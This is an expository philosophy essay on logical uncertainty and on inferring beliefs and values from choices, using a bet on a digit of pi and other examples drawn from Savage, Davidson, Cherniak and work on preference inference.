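# Must an Agent Value Logical Correctness? Logical Uncertainty and the Attribution of Values

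## The question and the terms it needs

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. A person can know what pi is and how to compute its digits, and still have no idea whether the millionth decimal digit is even. Suppose a bookmaker offers this person a ticket that costs $4 and pays $10 if that digit is even and nothing if it is odd. The offer closes in ten seconds, which is too soon to compute the digit. Should the person buy the ticket?

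Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know the outcome, has a ready answer for a bet on a coin toss at the same price. (An agent is anything that chooses between acts, such as a person, a firm, an animal, or perhaps a machine.) The digit is harder because chance has no part in it, and an agent that accepts the definition of pi has in a sense already accepted the answer. If the agent treats the digit like a coin toss, does it make a logical mistake, and must it care? More generally, must an agent value logical correctness, which means holding consistent beliefs and drawing only valid inferences?

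### What the ticket is worth

A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is of something. Natural degrees of belief are easy to find for a digit that nobody has time to compute. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks readers for the 10^100th digit of pi on the spot and expects them to assign about 1/10 to each possible value. Five of the ten digits are even, so an agent who treats the millionth digit the same way assigns 1/2 to its being even.

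The other ingredient is utility, a measure of how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an act, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. Let one dollar count as one unit of utility, which is harmless for sums this small. A buyer gains $6 if the digit is even and loses $4 if it is odd:

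buy: 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × (−4) = 1

decline: 0

An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore buys, and would go on buying at any price below $5.

Nothing in this sum depends on the digit being random, but that by itself is no objection. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, recall the mathematician Émile Borel's remark that it makes sense to be uncertain about a coin that has already landed, so long as nobody has looked. The digit seems to be in the same position, except that the coin's owner lacks information and has to uncover the coin to get it, while the bettor on pi already has all the information needed and only has to compute the digit.

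### Savage's difficulty

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the theory of personal probability its standard form, thought this difference serious enough to raise as a difficulty for his own theory. Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, told an audience of philosophers that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi would need to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He explained that the theory's postulates imply that one should behave in accordance with the logical implications of everything one knows. He thought some departures from the theory were inevitable and "some even laudable". He was inclined to believe that adding the cost of thinking to the theory would lead to paradox, but admitted that he could not prove it. The commentator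 園 (2001), who reprints the talk paragraph by paragraph in *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について*, suggests one way the paradox might arise. An agent that wanted to work out the cost of the computation in full detail would have to follow its steps, and would therefore already have computed the digit.

The problem lies in the theory's notion of a state. Savage described a decision in terms of states of the world, consequences and acts. A state is a possible list of answers to all the questions that matter to the decision, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For the ticket only one question matters, and it seems to give two states, "even" and "odd". Buying the ticket assigns +$6 to the first and −$4 to the second. With a coin, both states are ways the world could be, but with the digit, one of them is arithmetically false and therefore impossible. The bettor does not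 know which one to rule out, and the calculation above worked only because it included both.

Ian Hacking, whose reply followed Savage's talk in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*, called the problem entirely general, not specific to pi. He is reported as holding that somebody can know one thing, know that it implies another, know how to draw the inference, and still not know the conclusion, simply because they never thought to put the pieces together. A man who knows that the library shuts at noon on Wednesdays, and that today is Wednesday, can still walk there at three. Savage thought the example of the digit understated the problem, and he also gave the example of a ten-word telegram. The possible telegrams form a finite list, and the sender can rule out most of them at once. Yet after the sender has done his best, a friend may suggest a clear improvement, which shows that the sender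 did not know which message suited him best even though he had every word available.

The difficulty was still under discussion in 2019. The conference talk *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* starts from "Savage's challenge", reviews two earlier strategies for meeting it and proposes a third.

### Logical omniscience

Savage's complaint has a general name. Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Nobody has to add it to the theory as a separate postulate, because it comes in with the probability axioms. Hosni and Landes state the axioms for sentences, which makes this easy to see:

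1. A logical truth has probability 1, and a contradiction has probability 0.
2. If one sentence follows from another, it is at least as probable as the other.
3. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Degrees of belief are coherent when they satisfy these axioms. Decision theorists also call preferences coherent when they satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The usual arguments for coherence rely on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

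By the second axiom, two sentences that follow from each other are equally probable, since neither can be less probable than the other. This holds even if the only proof of their equivalence is four hundred pages long and nobody has written it yet. Suppose an agent is certain of T, which consists of the axioms of arithmetic and a definition of pi, so that P(T) = 1. If the millionth digit of pi is even, then "the digit is even" follows from T, and by the second axiom its probability is at least P(T), which is 1. If the digit is odd, then "the digit is odd" has probability 1 by the same argument, and by the third axiom "the digit is even" has probability 0. Neither case allows a probability of 1/2, so a coherent agent that is sure of arithmetic must value the ticket at either $6 or −$4, and not at the sensible-looking figure of $1.

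An article on logical uncertainty at LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and decision-making, shows what happens if the agent keeps its 1/2 in a bet on the googolth digit. One of the two parities is wrong and so contradicts arithmetic. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the wrong parity and arithmetic together imply that the bettor will win a billion dollars. The bettor gives the wrong parity a probability of 1/2, so by the second axiom it must give at least 1/2 to winning the billion dollars, and should pay up to $500 million for the bet. By the same reasoning it must give at least 1/2 to winning exactly two billion dollars, and at least 1/2 to winning nothing. These three outcomes exclude one another, and the third axiom does not allow their probabilities to add up to 1.5. The agent must therefore give up the 1/2, its certainty about arithmetic, or one of the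 axioms.

An agent can avoid the contradiction by using a less expressive language, because the axioms apply only to logical relations that its language can express. Hosni and Landes work with propositional logic, in which a letter such as *p* can stand for a whole sentence without showing its inner structure. If an agent represents "the millionth digit of pi is even" as *p*, and no sentence in its language connects *p* to arithmetic, it can assign *p* a probability of 1/2 and still be coherent. But such an agent can't express why pi has the digits it has, and it couldn't use half of the computation if somebody gave it.

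Coherence is also a stricter standard in the case of pi than in ordinary betting. An agent that is 90 percent sure of heads and another that is 90 percent sure of tails can both be coherent, and the axioms do not favour either. In mathematics, once an agent is certain of the starting points, only one degree of belief is coherent wherever a proof exists, and it is the correct one. A bettor must therefore be certain of the right answer to be coherent about the millionth digit.

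An agent cannot avoid the problem by declining mathematical bets, either. The LessWrong article notes that anyone who weighs a hypothesis against evidence has to know how probable the hypothesis makes that evidence, and therefore what the hypothesis implies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what any given game will do when he presses a given button. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to act on. She is smaller than that world and cannot store even one complete, detailed hypothesis about how it works. Standard theory describes agents like Alexei, but every actual bettor is in Emmy's position. Demski and Garrabrant list how to combine logic with probability for such agents among the open problems of their field.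 One prominent attempt is logical induction, a 2016 algorithm that prices mathematical statements in a simulated betting market.

### Four things the question can mean

So the person who pays $4 at odds of one half is incoherent by the strict standard, and most people would have done the same. Whether this person fails to value logical correctness depends on what "valuing logical correctness" means, and people use the phrase to make at least four different claims.

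The most literal reading is that the agent must want correctness for its own sake. Philosophers call such a want a terminal value. The ticket can be used to test for one. After the bet is settled, someone could offer to tell the agent the digit for a dollar. If the agent pays despite having no further use for the digit, it values being right about pi. On this reading, the claim is that every agent has some want of this kind.

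An instrumental value is something an agent wants because it helps to get something else. Suppose a gambler with no interest in pi can bet on one of its digits. The gambler may pay well to learn the digit before the bet closes and nothing a minute later, because it is useful only for winning money. If the bookmaker settled bets by a printed table that had a misprint, the gambler would want the misprinted digit rather than the correct one. The claim that all agents must value logic instrumentally is therefore a claim about how often correct reasoning helps agents get what they want, and how much time and effort it takes.

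Neither kind of wanting guarantees success. A mathematician who loves pi might compute the million digits by hand, drop a carry in the third year, and end up so certain of the wrong parity that she bets her house on it. By the axioms she does worse than the casual bettor, because she assigns probability 1 to a sentence that her own beliefs refute. Yet nobody would infer from her mistake that she didn't care about getting the answer right.

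A third claim is that respect for logic is a constitutive norm, whatever the agent wants. A constitutive norm is a rule that a system must follow to count as having beliefs, or as an agent, at all. Someone who slides a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, even if he wants to keep playing. Likewise, imagine a bettor who announces that the digit is even and also that it is odd, and who buys and sells tickets on both with no pattern in the prices. After a while it becomes hard to say that this bettor believes anything about the digit. If that is right, having a belief involves some respect for logic. How much is a separate question, since a person who has not worked out the millionth digit shows none of this disorder. Following rules is certainly not enough to make a system an agent. A pocket calculator follows arithmetic far more faithfully than the mathematician does, but it wants nothing,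 either for its own sake or as a means.

Still, someone watching the calculator might find it convenient to say that it is trying to get the right answer. This brings in the last claim, that an observer has to describe an agent *as if* it wanted logical correctness. The idea has roots in Savage's method of inferring beliefs from choices. He considered pairs of acts that offer the same prize and differ only in the event that wins it. If a person prefers the first act, he said, we might ordinarily say that the person thinks the first event more probable. Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, credits Savage with showing how to make it compelling that people should behave as though their beliefs were subjective probabilities, which leaves open what goes on inside them. Savage meant the theory as a norm by which people could police their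 own decisions, and thought it had very limited use as psychology. But an observer can also apply it to someone else, using a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility.

This goes wrong with the ticket. Suppose the digit is odd. The observer sees the agent pay $4 for a ticket that, as a matter of arithmetic, could never have paid anything. An observer who insists on describing the agent as coherent and sure of arithmetic has to conclude that it knew the digit was odd and preferred losing $4 to keeping it. The observer could instead say that the agent has doubts about arithmetic, or that it likes money as much as anyone but had only ten seconds to work out a million digits. The last explanation is surely the right one, and it is the only one of the three that a theory assuming logical omniscience rules out.

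## Reading beliefs and values off an agent's choices

An observer who sees somebody pay $4 for the ticket on pi learns little from that purchase. The buyer might be confident that the digit is even, or enjoy gambling, or have misread the price. Savage showed that a much longer record of choices can narrow the explanations down to one set of probabilities and, apart from the choice of scale, one set of utilities. His result is the best known of the representation theorems. It applies only to agents whose choices obey certain axioms, and it assumes that the agent makes no logical mistakes, which is a problem for an observer trying to understand an agent that does make them.

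### From choices to numbers

Savage's agent ranks acts, which are functions from states to outcomes. As Elliott explains in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* (2017), the ranking is meant to record what the agent is disposed to choose, so an observer learns it by finding out which of two acts the agent would choose if it had to take one. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the digit is even.

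Savage's axioms restrict this ranking. The agent must be able to compare any two acts, and if it prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, it must prefer *f* to *h*. If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, only their outcomes inside that event may affect the agent's preference between them. Other axioms separate the agent's tastes from its beliefs, so that which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.

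The observer can learn how such an agent ranks outcomes by offering it constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. For example, it prefers a guaranteed $10 to a guaranteed $0. Bets with the same prize show which events it considers more likely. To turn that ranking into numbers, the observer can use coin tosses. Suppose the agent is indifferent between bets on any two of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. The observer offers a choice between $10 if the digit is even and $10 if the coin produces one of *k* listed sequences. If the agent prefers to bet on the digit when *k* is 511 and on the coin when *k* is 513, its probability for "even" lies between 511/1,024 and 513/1,024, a range that the observer can narrow by using more tosses.

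The last step is to find the agent's utilities. Let $0 have utility 0 and $10 have utility 1. If the agent is indifferent between $4 for certain and a 40 percent chance of $10, then $4 has utility 0.4.

Savage proved that if the ranking obeys his axioms, there is a probability P and a utility U for which the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. P is unique, and U is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

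The theorem shows that an observer *can* describe the agent in this way, but the description may still be false. Elliott points out that the uniqueness holds only relative to a decision rule. An agent might have a confidence of 1/4 in "even" and 1/4 in "odd", and always take the square root of a confidence before using it to weight an outcome. Since the square root of 1/4 is 1/2, this agent buys and declines the same tickets as a coherent bettor would. An observer using Savage's theorem will report probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, and will not notice that the agent's degrees of belief don't add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* also warn that preferences could satisfy all the axioms and still have little to do with the agent's actual beliefs and desires.

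Some philosophers close this gap by assuming what Elliott calls preference functionalism, the view that degrees of belief are, largely or entirely, whatever makes best sense of an agent's preferences. If so, a description that fits all the preferences can't be wrong. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices, not as the disposition to make them. On that view, the square-root agent is incoherent even though its bets don't show it.

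### Where logic comes in

Treating acts as functions brings in logic before the axioms, none of which refer to it. Two functions that give the same outcome in every state are the same function, so two descriptions of the same act must have the same place in the ranking.

A ticket pays $10 if 391 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, which it is, because 17 × 23 = 391. If every state is logically possible, the ticket pays $10 in every state, so it is the same act as a gift of $10. Yet many people with only a few seconds to think would pay less than $10 for the ticket. Savage's framework cannot represent this preference, even as an irrational one. An observer must therefore conclude either that the axioms do not apply to such a person or that the person was choosing between other acts.

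One remedy is to have the agent rank descriptions. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) identify actions with descriptions in a simple language, and construct the states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities as part of the representation theorem. "The ticket on 391" and "a gift of $10" are different descriptions, so the agent can in principle rank them differently. The axioms the theorist adopts then explicitly determine how much logic the agent has to respect.

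Savage's use of functions also makes an agent's preferences hard to observe. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that the agent must rank every function from states to outcomes, including acts it considers impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip. Nobody can watch an agent choose between such acts, so many of the choices from which Savage derives probabilities and utilities have to be hypothetical.

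### Trading probability against utility

Even if an observer has the complete record and the agent maximizes expected utility, the record fits more than one combination of beliefs and values. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a recipe for finding another. For any statement *e* about the world, Taylor doubles the probability of every state in which *e* holds, leaves the other states alone, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taylor then halves the utility of everything that happens in the states where *e* holds.

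Let *e* be "the digit is even", and let the agent start with a probability of 1/2 for each parity. Doubling gives weights of 1 and 1/2, and rescaling turns these into 2/3 and 1/3. The $6 gain now counts as 3, because it arrives in the state where *e* holds:

buy, original description: 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × (−4) = 1

buy, new description: 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × (−4) = 2/3

Declining is worth 0 under both descriptions, so the agent buys either way. If the price rises, it stops buying at $5 under both. The descriptions also agree on every other choice, because the doubling and the halving cancel in every state and the rescaling multiplies every act's expected utility by 2/3.

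The factor can be any number greater than zero, not just two. If the observer multiplies the weight of "even" by 99 and divides the utilities there by 99, the observer will describe the bettor as someone who is 99 percent sure that the digit is even but has little use for money if it is.

All of these alternative descriptions require utility to depend on the state. A dollar must be worth less to the bettor if the digit is even than if it is odd. In Savage's representation, a dollar has the same utility in every state, and if the observer insists on this, only the original description remains.

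One of Savage's axioms seems to require that the agent's own utilities not depend on the state. As *Context-dependent Utilities* explains, the axiom requires that the preference between two constant acts, given some event, not depend on the event. This excludes a person who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain but an ice cream to an umbrella in the sun. It allows a bettor who always prefers more dollars to fewer but cares about them twice as much in one state as in the other. No axiom about choices could exclude that bettor without also excluding the ordinary bettor, because the two make identical choices. So the uniqueness of the probabilities in Savage's theorem depends partly on the theorist's decision to consider only utilities that ignore the state. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler keep Savage's framework but let utility depend on events,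 and find that the subjective probabilities are then not unique. They propose economic grounds for selecting one of them.

It is often a mistake to ignore how the state of the world affects the value of money. A dollar is worth more to someone whose house has just burned down, and an observer who overlooks this will overestimate how likely buyers of fire insurance think a fire is. It is harder to see why a dollar would be worth half as much to anyone because a digit of pi was even. That is a sensible reason to prefer the original description of the bettor, but it comes from the observer's knowledge of people, not from the record of bets.

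### Demski's rotation

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, describes a similar trade in a theory that doesn't separate acts, states and outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the theory, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its representation theorem. The agent ranks propositions, including ones about what it does, such as "I buy the ticket and the digit is even". Each proposition has a probability, P, and a desirability, V, which measures how welcome the proposition would be to the agent if true.

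Demski, who credits the idea to his co-author Scott Garrabrant, draws each proposition as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal length is P and its vertical length is Q, which is P times V. If two propositions cannot both be true, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows, because P and Q both add. Desirability is the arrow's slope, Q divided by P, so the agent prefers the proposition whose arrow has the greater slope.

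If we turn or skew the whole drawing, arrows that added up before still add up, and the steeper of two arrows stays steeper as long as every arrow still points to the right. But the horizontal and vertical lengths change, so the same ranking now comes with different probabilities and desirabilities. Demski calls this a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation.

In the ticket example, suppose that buying and declining are equally probable and independent of the digit, and that we skew the drawing by adding a tenth of each Q to the corresponding P.

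| Proposition | Old P | Old V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, even | 0.25 | 6 | 0.40 | 3.75 |
| Buy, odd | 0.25 | −4 | 0.15 | −6.67 |
| Decline, even | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Decline, odd | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Buy | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Decline | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The new probabilities of the four cases add up to 1.05, but dividing them all by 1.05 would not change the ranking, and buying is still better than declining. However, the agent now appears to believe that the digit is even with probability 0.40/0.55, or about 73 percent, if it buys the ticket, and only 50 percent if it declines. The observer has attributed to the agent the strange belief that buying the ticket is evidence about pi, and has adjusted the agent's attributed desires so that this belief doesn't affect what it does.

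The skewing also changes which propositions are more probable than others. "Buy, even" and "buy, odd" were equally probable at first, and one is now more than twice as probable as the other. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a theorem that two probability functions on the kind of infinite domain Bolker uses must be identical if they rank all propositions in the same order. So whenever two different probability functions fit the same preferences, they rank at least one pair of propositions differently. An observer who relies on preferences alone therefore cannot recover even the agent's ranking of propositions by probability.

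The drawing can turn only so far, because no probability may become negative. In the table, the skewing works only if every desirability is above −10. If an agent's desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, no skewing would be possible, and its probabilities would be unique.

Another objection is that the table gives the agent probabilities for its own choices. Elliott names several philosophers who deny that anyone can have degrees of belief about an act they are still deliberating about, and some of them consider it an advantage of Savage's theory that it doesn't require any. Elliott finds this denial implausible. Taylor's example doesn't depend on who is right, since it assigns no probabilities to acts. Demski thinks the rotation makes it more natural to treat probability as partly a measure of how much an agent cares about what happens in a given world.

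### Three explanations of a bad bet

Suppose an agent pays $8 for a ticket that pays $10 if 391 is prime. The ticket is worthless because 391 is 17 × 23, and an observer wants to know why the agent bought it.

The agent may have a false belief. Perhaps it memorized a list of primes that mistakenly included 391, and it now gives "391 is prime" a probability of at least 0.8.

Perhaps the agent didn't finish a computation. It may have divided 391 by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, found no factor, and run out of time with only 17 and 19 left to try. In that case it is overconfident, but none of the facts it started from was wrong.

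Or the agent may assign a probability of only 0.2 to 391 being prime, but value a dollar sixteen times as much if it is. At a price of $8, the agent gains $2 if 391 is prime and loses $8 if it isn't. Since 0.2 × 16 × 2 equals 0.8 × 8, the ticket is just worth buying. If the probability is 0.01, a dollar has to matter 396 times as much. If the probability is zero, no multiple is large enough. The observer can therefore use this explanation only if the agent assigns some probability to a situation that logic rules out, which Savage's theory does not allow when all its states are logically possible.

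The last explanation is absurd for 391, but not for every mathematical question. A bank whose codes are safe only as long as nobody can factor large numbers quickly might knowingly overpay for a ticket that wins if a fast method exists. The bank may be fairly sure that there is no such method, but it still has a good reason to want money if there is one, because it would then lose its customers.

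Further behaviour can help distinguish the explanations. One test is to show the agent a proof that 17 × 23 = 391 and offer the ticket again. An agent that had run out of time will check the multiplication and refuse to pay anything. An agent that had relied on a faulty list will probably do the same, although one that had learned its multiplication tables wrongly may reject the proof. In that case it should also make mistakes elsewhere, such as when paying for 17 boxes of 23 eggs. An agent with a special concern may accept the proof, count the eggs correctly, and buy the ticket anyway.

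The observer can also look at which mistakes the agent makes. An agent that runs out of time should be as likely to get 437 (19 × 23) wrong as 391, and should never get 15 wrong. It should do better with more time and be willing to pay for a calculator. An agent misled by a list will be wrong about the numbers on the list, even the easy ones. A bettor with a special concern has no use for the calculator if it already knows the answer, and its odd prices should vary with whatever it cares about.

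These tests distinguish agents that behave differently, but they cannot single out one description of any given agent, because Taylor's trade still works after the agent gets new evidence. The evidence changes each state's probability by the same factor on both descriptions, so the extra weight and the reduced utility still cancel. An agent that stops buying as soon as it sees the proof can still be described as having a special concern, provided that the proof also lowers the weight the agent gives to the case in which 391 is prime. The tests do change how contrived each description looks, so it is natural to hope that an observer could choose the least contrived one.

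### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this hope fails. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods by which a machine infers what people want from what they do. They describe an agent by its policy, which specifies what it does in every situation. They explain the policy by a reward function, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if together they produce its policy.

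Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore its input and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. More observation does not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the whole policy. The resulting mistakes can be large in practice, because whatever the observer does on the agent's behalf is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the agent.

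Results of this kind often disappear once the observer prefers simple hypotheses to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and show that three absurd explanations are then among the simplest that fit. Applied to the bettor on 391, they are as follows:

- The bettor wants nothing, and has a planner that produces its actual behaviour regardless of what it wants.
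- The bettor is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does, which includes paying $8 for a worthless ticket.
- The bettor hates everything it does, and reliably picks the action that it likes least.

Running a planner on its reward function produces the agent's policy and takes very little extra code, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three absurd explanations consists of the policy and a few more lines, so each is close to the minimum complexity. A related proof covers sensible explanations. If the planner and reward function in an explanation that fits are both reversed, the agent wants the opposite and pursues it backwards. The behaviour is the same and the complexity almost the same. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the bettor wanted to win money or to lose it.

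The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which a short program can do things like reverse a reward function. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because one could design a language in which the true explanation has the code "0" and every other explanation is extremely long. The assumption is easy to meet, since ordinary languages can do these things in a few lines.

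Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones, because an accurate planner would have to contain the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is plausible, but nobody has proved that these effect sizes add much information to what the policy already contains. The main point does not depend on the conjecture, because a sensible explanation would at best be as simple as its own reversal. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones does not help much either. The explanation on which the agent wants nothing remains among the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch how the other two absurd explanations can too.

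To infer a reward function from behaviour, the observer has to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one in machine learning is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This picks out a reward function, but it gives wrong results for people whose mistakes are systematic. For example, someone who makes the same bad bet every week would appear to prefer losing. Other researchers build particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner and infer the bias and the preferences together.

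The observer may also be able to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet Alice calls in either case. An observer who could inspect her decision procedure could see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when the chance of winning is high or low. Similarly, a record of the bettor's working that stopped after the division by 13 would be strong evidence that it ran out of time. Looking inside helps only if the parts of the procedure mean what they appear to mean, which is hard to establish for a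 human brain.

People judge one another's beliefs and desires every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The best-known candidate for such an assumption about logic is the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that others mostly reason well and that most of their beliefs are true.

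## How much logic an agent must follow to have beliefs at all

Davidson meant his principle of charity as a condition on having beliefs. If a creature's words and actions were so disordered that no interpreter could find a pattern in them, then on his view it would have no beliefs, not even false ones. Logical correctness would then be a constitutive norm of belief, at least up to some minimum. It is harder to say how high that minimum is and whether an agent has to care about meeting it.

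### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speakers accept, and when. But a speaker accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what the speaker believes, and the interpreter doesn't yet know either. To begin, the interpreter has to be charitable about the speakers' beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence, which concerns the speakers' logic, and a principle of correspondence, which concerns the truth of their beliefs about their surroundings.

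Suppose a bettor calls 4, 9, 16 and 25 "prime" and denies that 5, 7 and 11 are. An interpreter could attribute seven false beliefs about primes to him, but a much better interpretation is that he uses "prime" to mean "square". To have a mistaken belief about primes, a person must also have correct beliefs about them. The bettor who paid $8 for the ticket on 391 can be wrong about that number because he knows that 7 is prime and that 15 isn't. The same is true of logical words. If someone accepts every sentence both with and without the word "nem", an interpreter has no reason to translate "nem" as "not".

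Davidson drew conclusions about what belief is from what an interpreter needs. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces several of his doctrines to radical interpretation, including the claim that only creatures in communication with others can think, and raises questions about the force of his arguments. The step from what interpreters need to what belief is can be doubted. A mind too disorganized to interpret might have beliefs that nobody can identify, just as there may be distant planets that none of our methods can detect. Davidson can answer that beliefs are unlike planets, because having a belief just is being in a state that helps explain what one says and does. But that answer relies on a view of belief much like preference functionalism, and people who reject either view will probably reject both.

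Even Davidson allowed a good deal of inconsistency. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, recounts Davidson's example of Carlos, who is about to take a driving test. Carlos has failed twice and his instructor is discouraging, so he reasonably believes that he will fail again. He also believes that he will pass, because the thought of failing is painful. Davidson explained this as a split in Carlos's beliefs, caused by the pain. An interpreter can make sense of the split because the rest of what Carlos thinks is in order. But Davidson would not allow a single belief with the content "I will pass and I will not pass".

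Johnston goes further than Davidson, arguing that an interpreter can attribute inconsistent beliefs without giving up his general approach, and that some of these beliefs are rational. People think of a table as solid when they put plates on it and as mostly empty space when they study physics, and they may reason better with both beliefs than if they forced themselves to choose. Not every apparent contradiction involves inconsistent beliefs. Someone who said last year that lichen is a moss and now denies it may have learned something, and someone who says it to get a friend who fears fungus to come on a hike is lying.

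Some critics deny that an agent's beliefs must be even mostly consistent for an interpreter to understand them. A community might have a moral code that requires its members to believe whatever a neighbour tells them. They would soon believe many contradictory things, yet a visitor who knew the code could understand them easily. The example seems to show that the minimum consistency is lower than Davidson thought, but not that there is no minimum, because the visitor still expects a member who has heard that the well is dry to take the bucket somewhere else.

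### Cherniak's minimum

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak tried to describe the minimum directly. *Minimal Rationality* (1981), which he expanded into a book of the same name five years later, starts from two principles that are in tension. A creature with no rationality is not an agent, and every agent is finite. A finite agent cannot believe everything that follows from its beliefs or check them all for consistency. If its beliefs are built from 100 independent simple sentences, checking them against every combination of true and false would mean going through 2^100 combinations, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but no known method is fast in every case.

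Cherniak therefore required an agent to make only some of the inferences that would be useful to it. A minimally rational agent generally sees the direct consequences of its beliefs, avoids blatant inconsistencies, and reliably makes straightforward inferences when it needs them. The man who walked to the library on a Wednesday afternoon, although he knew it shut at noon, meets this standard as long as he usually connects such facts. The bettor on the millionth digit of pi also meets it, because computing that digit in ten seconds is not a straightforward inference.

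Cherniak's condition is far more plausible than logical omniscience, but it is vague in two places. "Some" has no exact number, and which inferences are straightforward varies from one creature to another. For example, 17 × 23 is no harder for a pocket calculator than 2 × 2. The missing number is not a serious fault, since "bald" has no exact boundary either and there are still clear cases on both sides. The variation between creatures matters more, because it leaves no single inference compulsory. An agent could fail to see that "the shop is open and sells milk" implies "the shop sells milk" and still meet the condition, if it made enough other inferences.

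In *The Universality of Logic*, Evnine argues that rationality requires certain particular logical abilities. The shop example gives this some appeal, since it is hard to say what believing that the shop is open and has milk could amount to in someone who never expected to find an open door or any milk. This view and the view that an agent must make enough inferences, but no particular ones, can both be partly right. A few very simple inferences may be compulsory, while an agent needs only enough of the rest.

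An agent satisfies Cherniak's condition and Evnine's thesis by making inferences, and it could do so even if it found logic boring. Neither sets any requirement on what the agent wants.

### Taylor's argument from justification

In *Is Requires Ought* (2019), Jessica Taylor argues that some agents need more than this. She holds that every claim about what *is* the case relies, openly or not, on at least one claim about what *ought* to be. She starts with rules for good thinking, which people usually phrase as commands, and finds it hard to imagine how anyone who followed no such rules could form accurate beliefs. She then gives the example of a plate on her desk. She believes the plate is there because she sees it, and she trusts what she sees because she thinks her visual system is for informing her about nearby objects and is working well. But saying what something is for is already close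 to saying what it ought to do. If she checks whether her eyes are working, she has to rely on her memory and other parts of her mind in the same way.

A commenter on the post said that a proof of one of Taylor's claims would be interesting, and she replied with six axioms about a reflective agent. The agent could be, for example, a woman who has multiplied 17 by 23 and concluded that 391 is not prime.

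1. She believes that 391 is not prime, and she believes that she believes it.
2. She believes that if she has this belief, some process produced it, that she is an essential part of that process, and that the process works well.
3. She believes that when such a process works well, she does her own part in it well.
4. If she believes that she does her part well, she believes that she is trying to. Taylor's reason is that good work is a narrow target, which nobody hits by accident, and that accidental success would not justify the belief anyway.
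5. She believes that if she is trying to do her part well, she has a set point for doing so. A set point is a condition that a system acts to maintain, as a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a room at that temperature.
6. If she believes that she has this set point, she has it. Otherwise, Taylor says, she would be incoherent.

The first five axioms imply that the woman believes she has a set point for doing her part of the checking well, and the sixth implies that she does have it. To derive an "ought", Taylor adds that a reasonable agent with a set point for something under its control believes that it ought to happen. So the woman believes that she ought to check her arithmetic properly.

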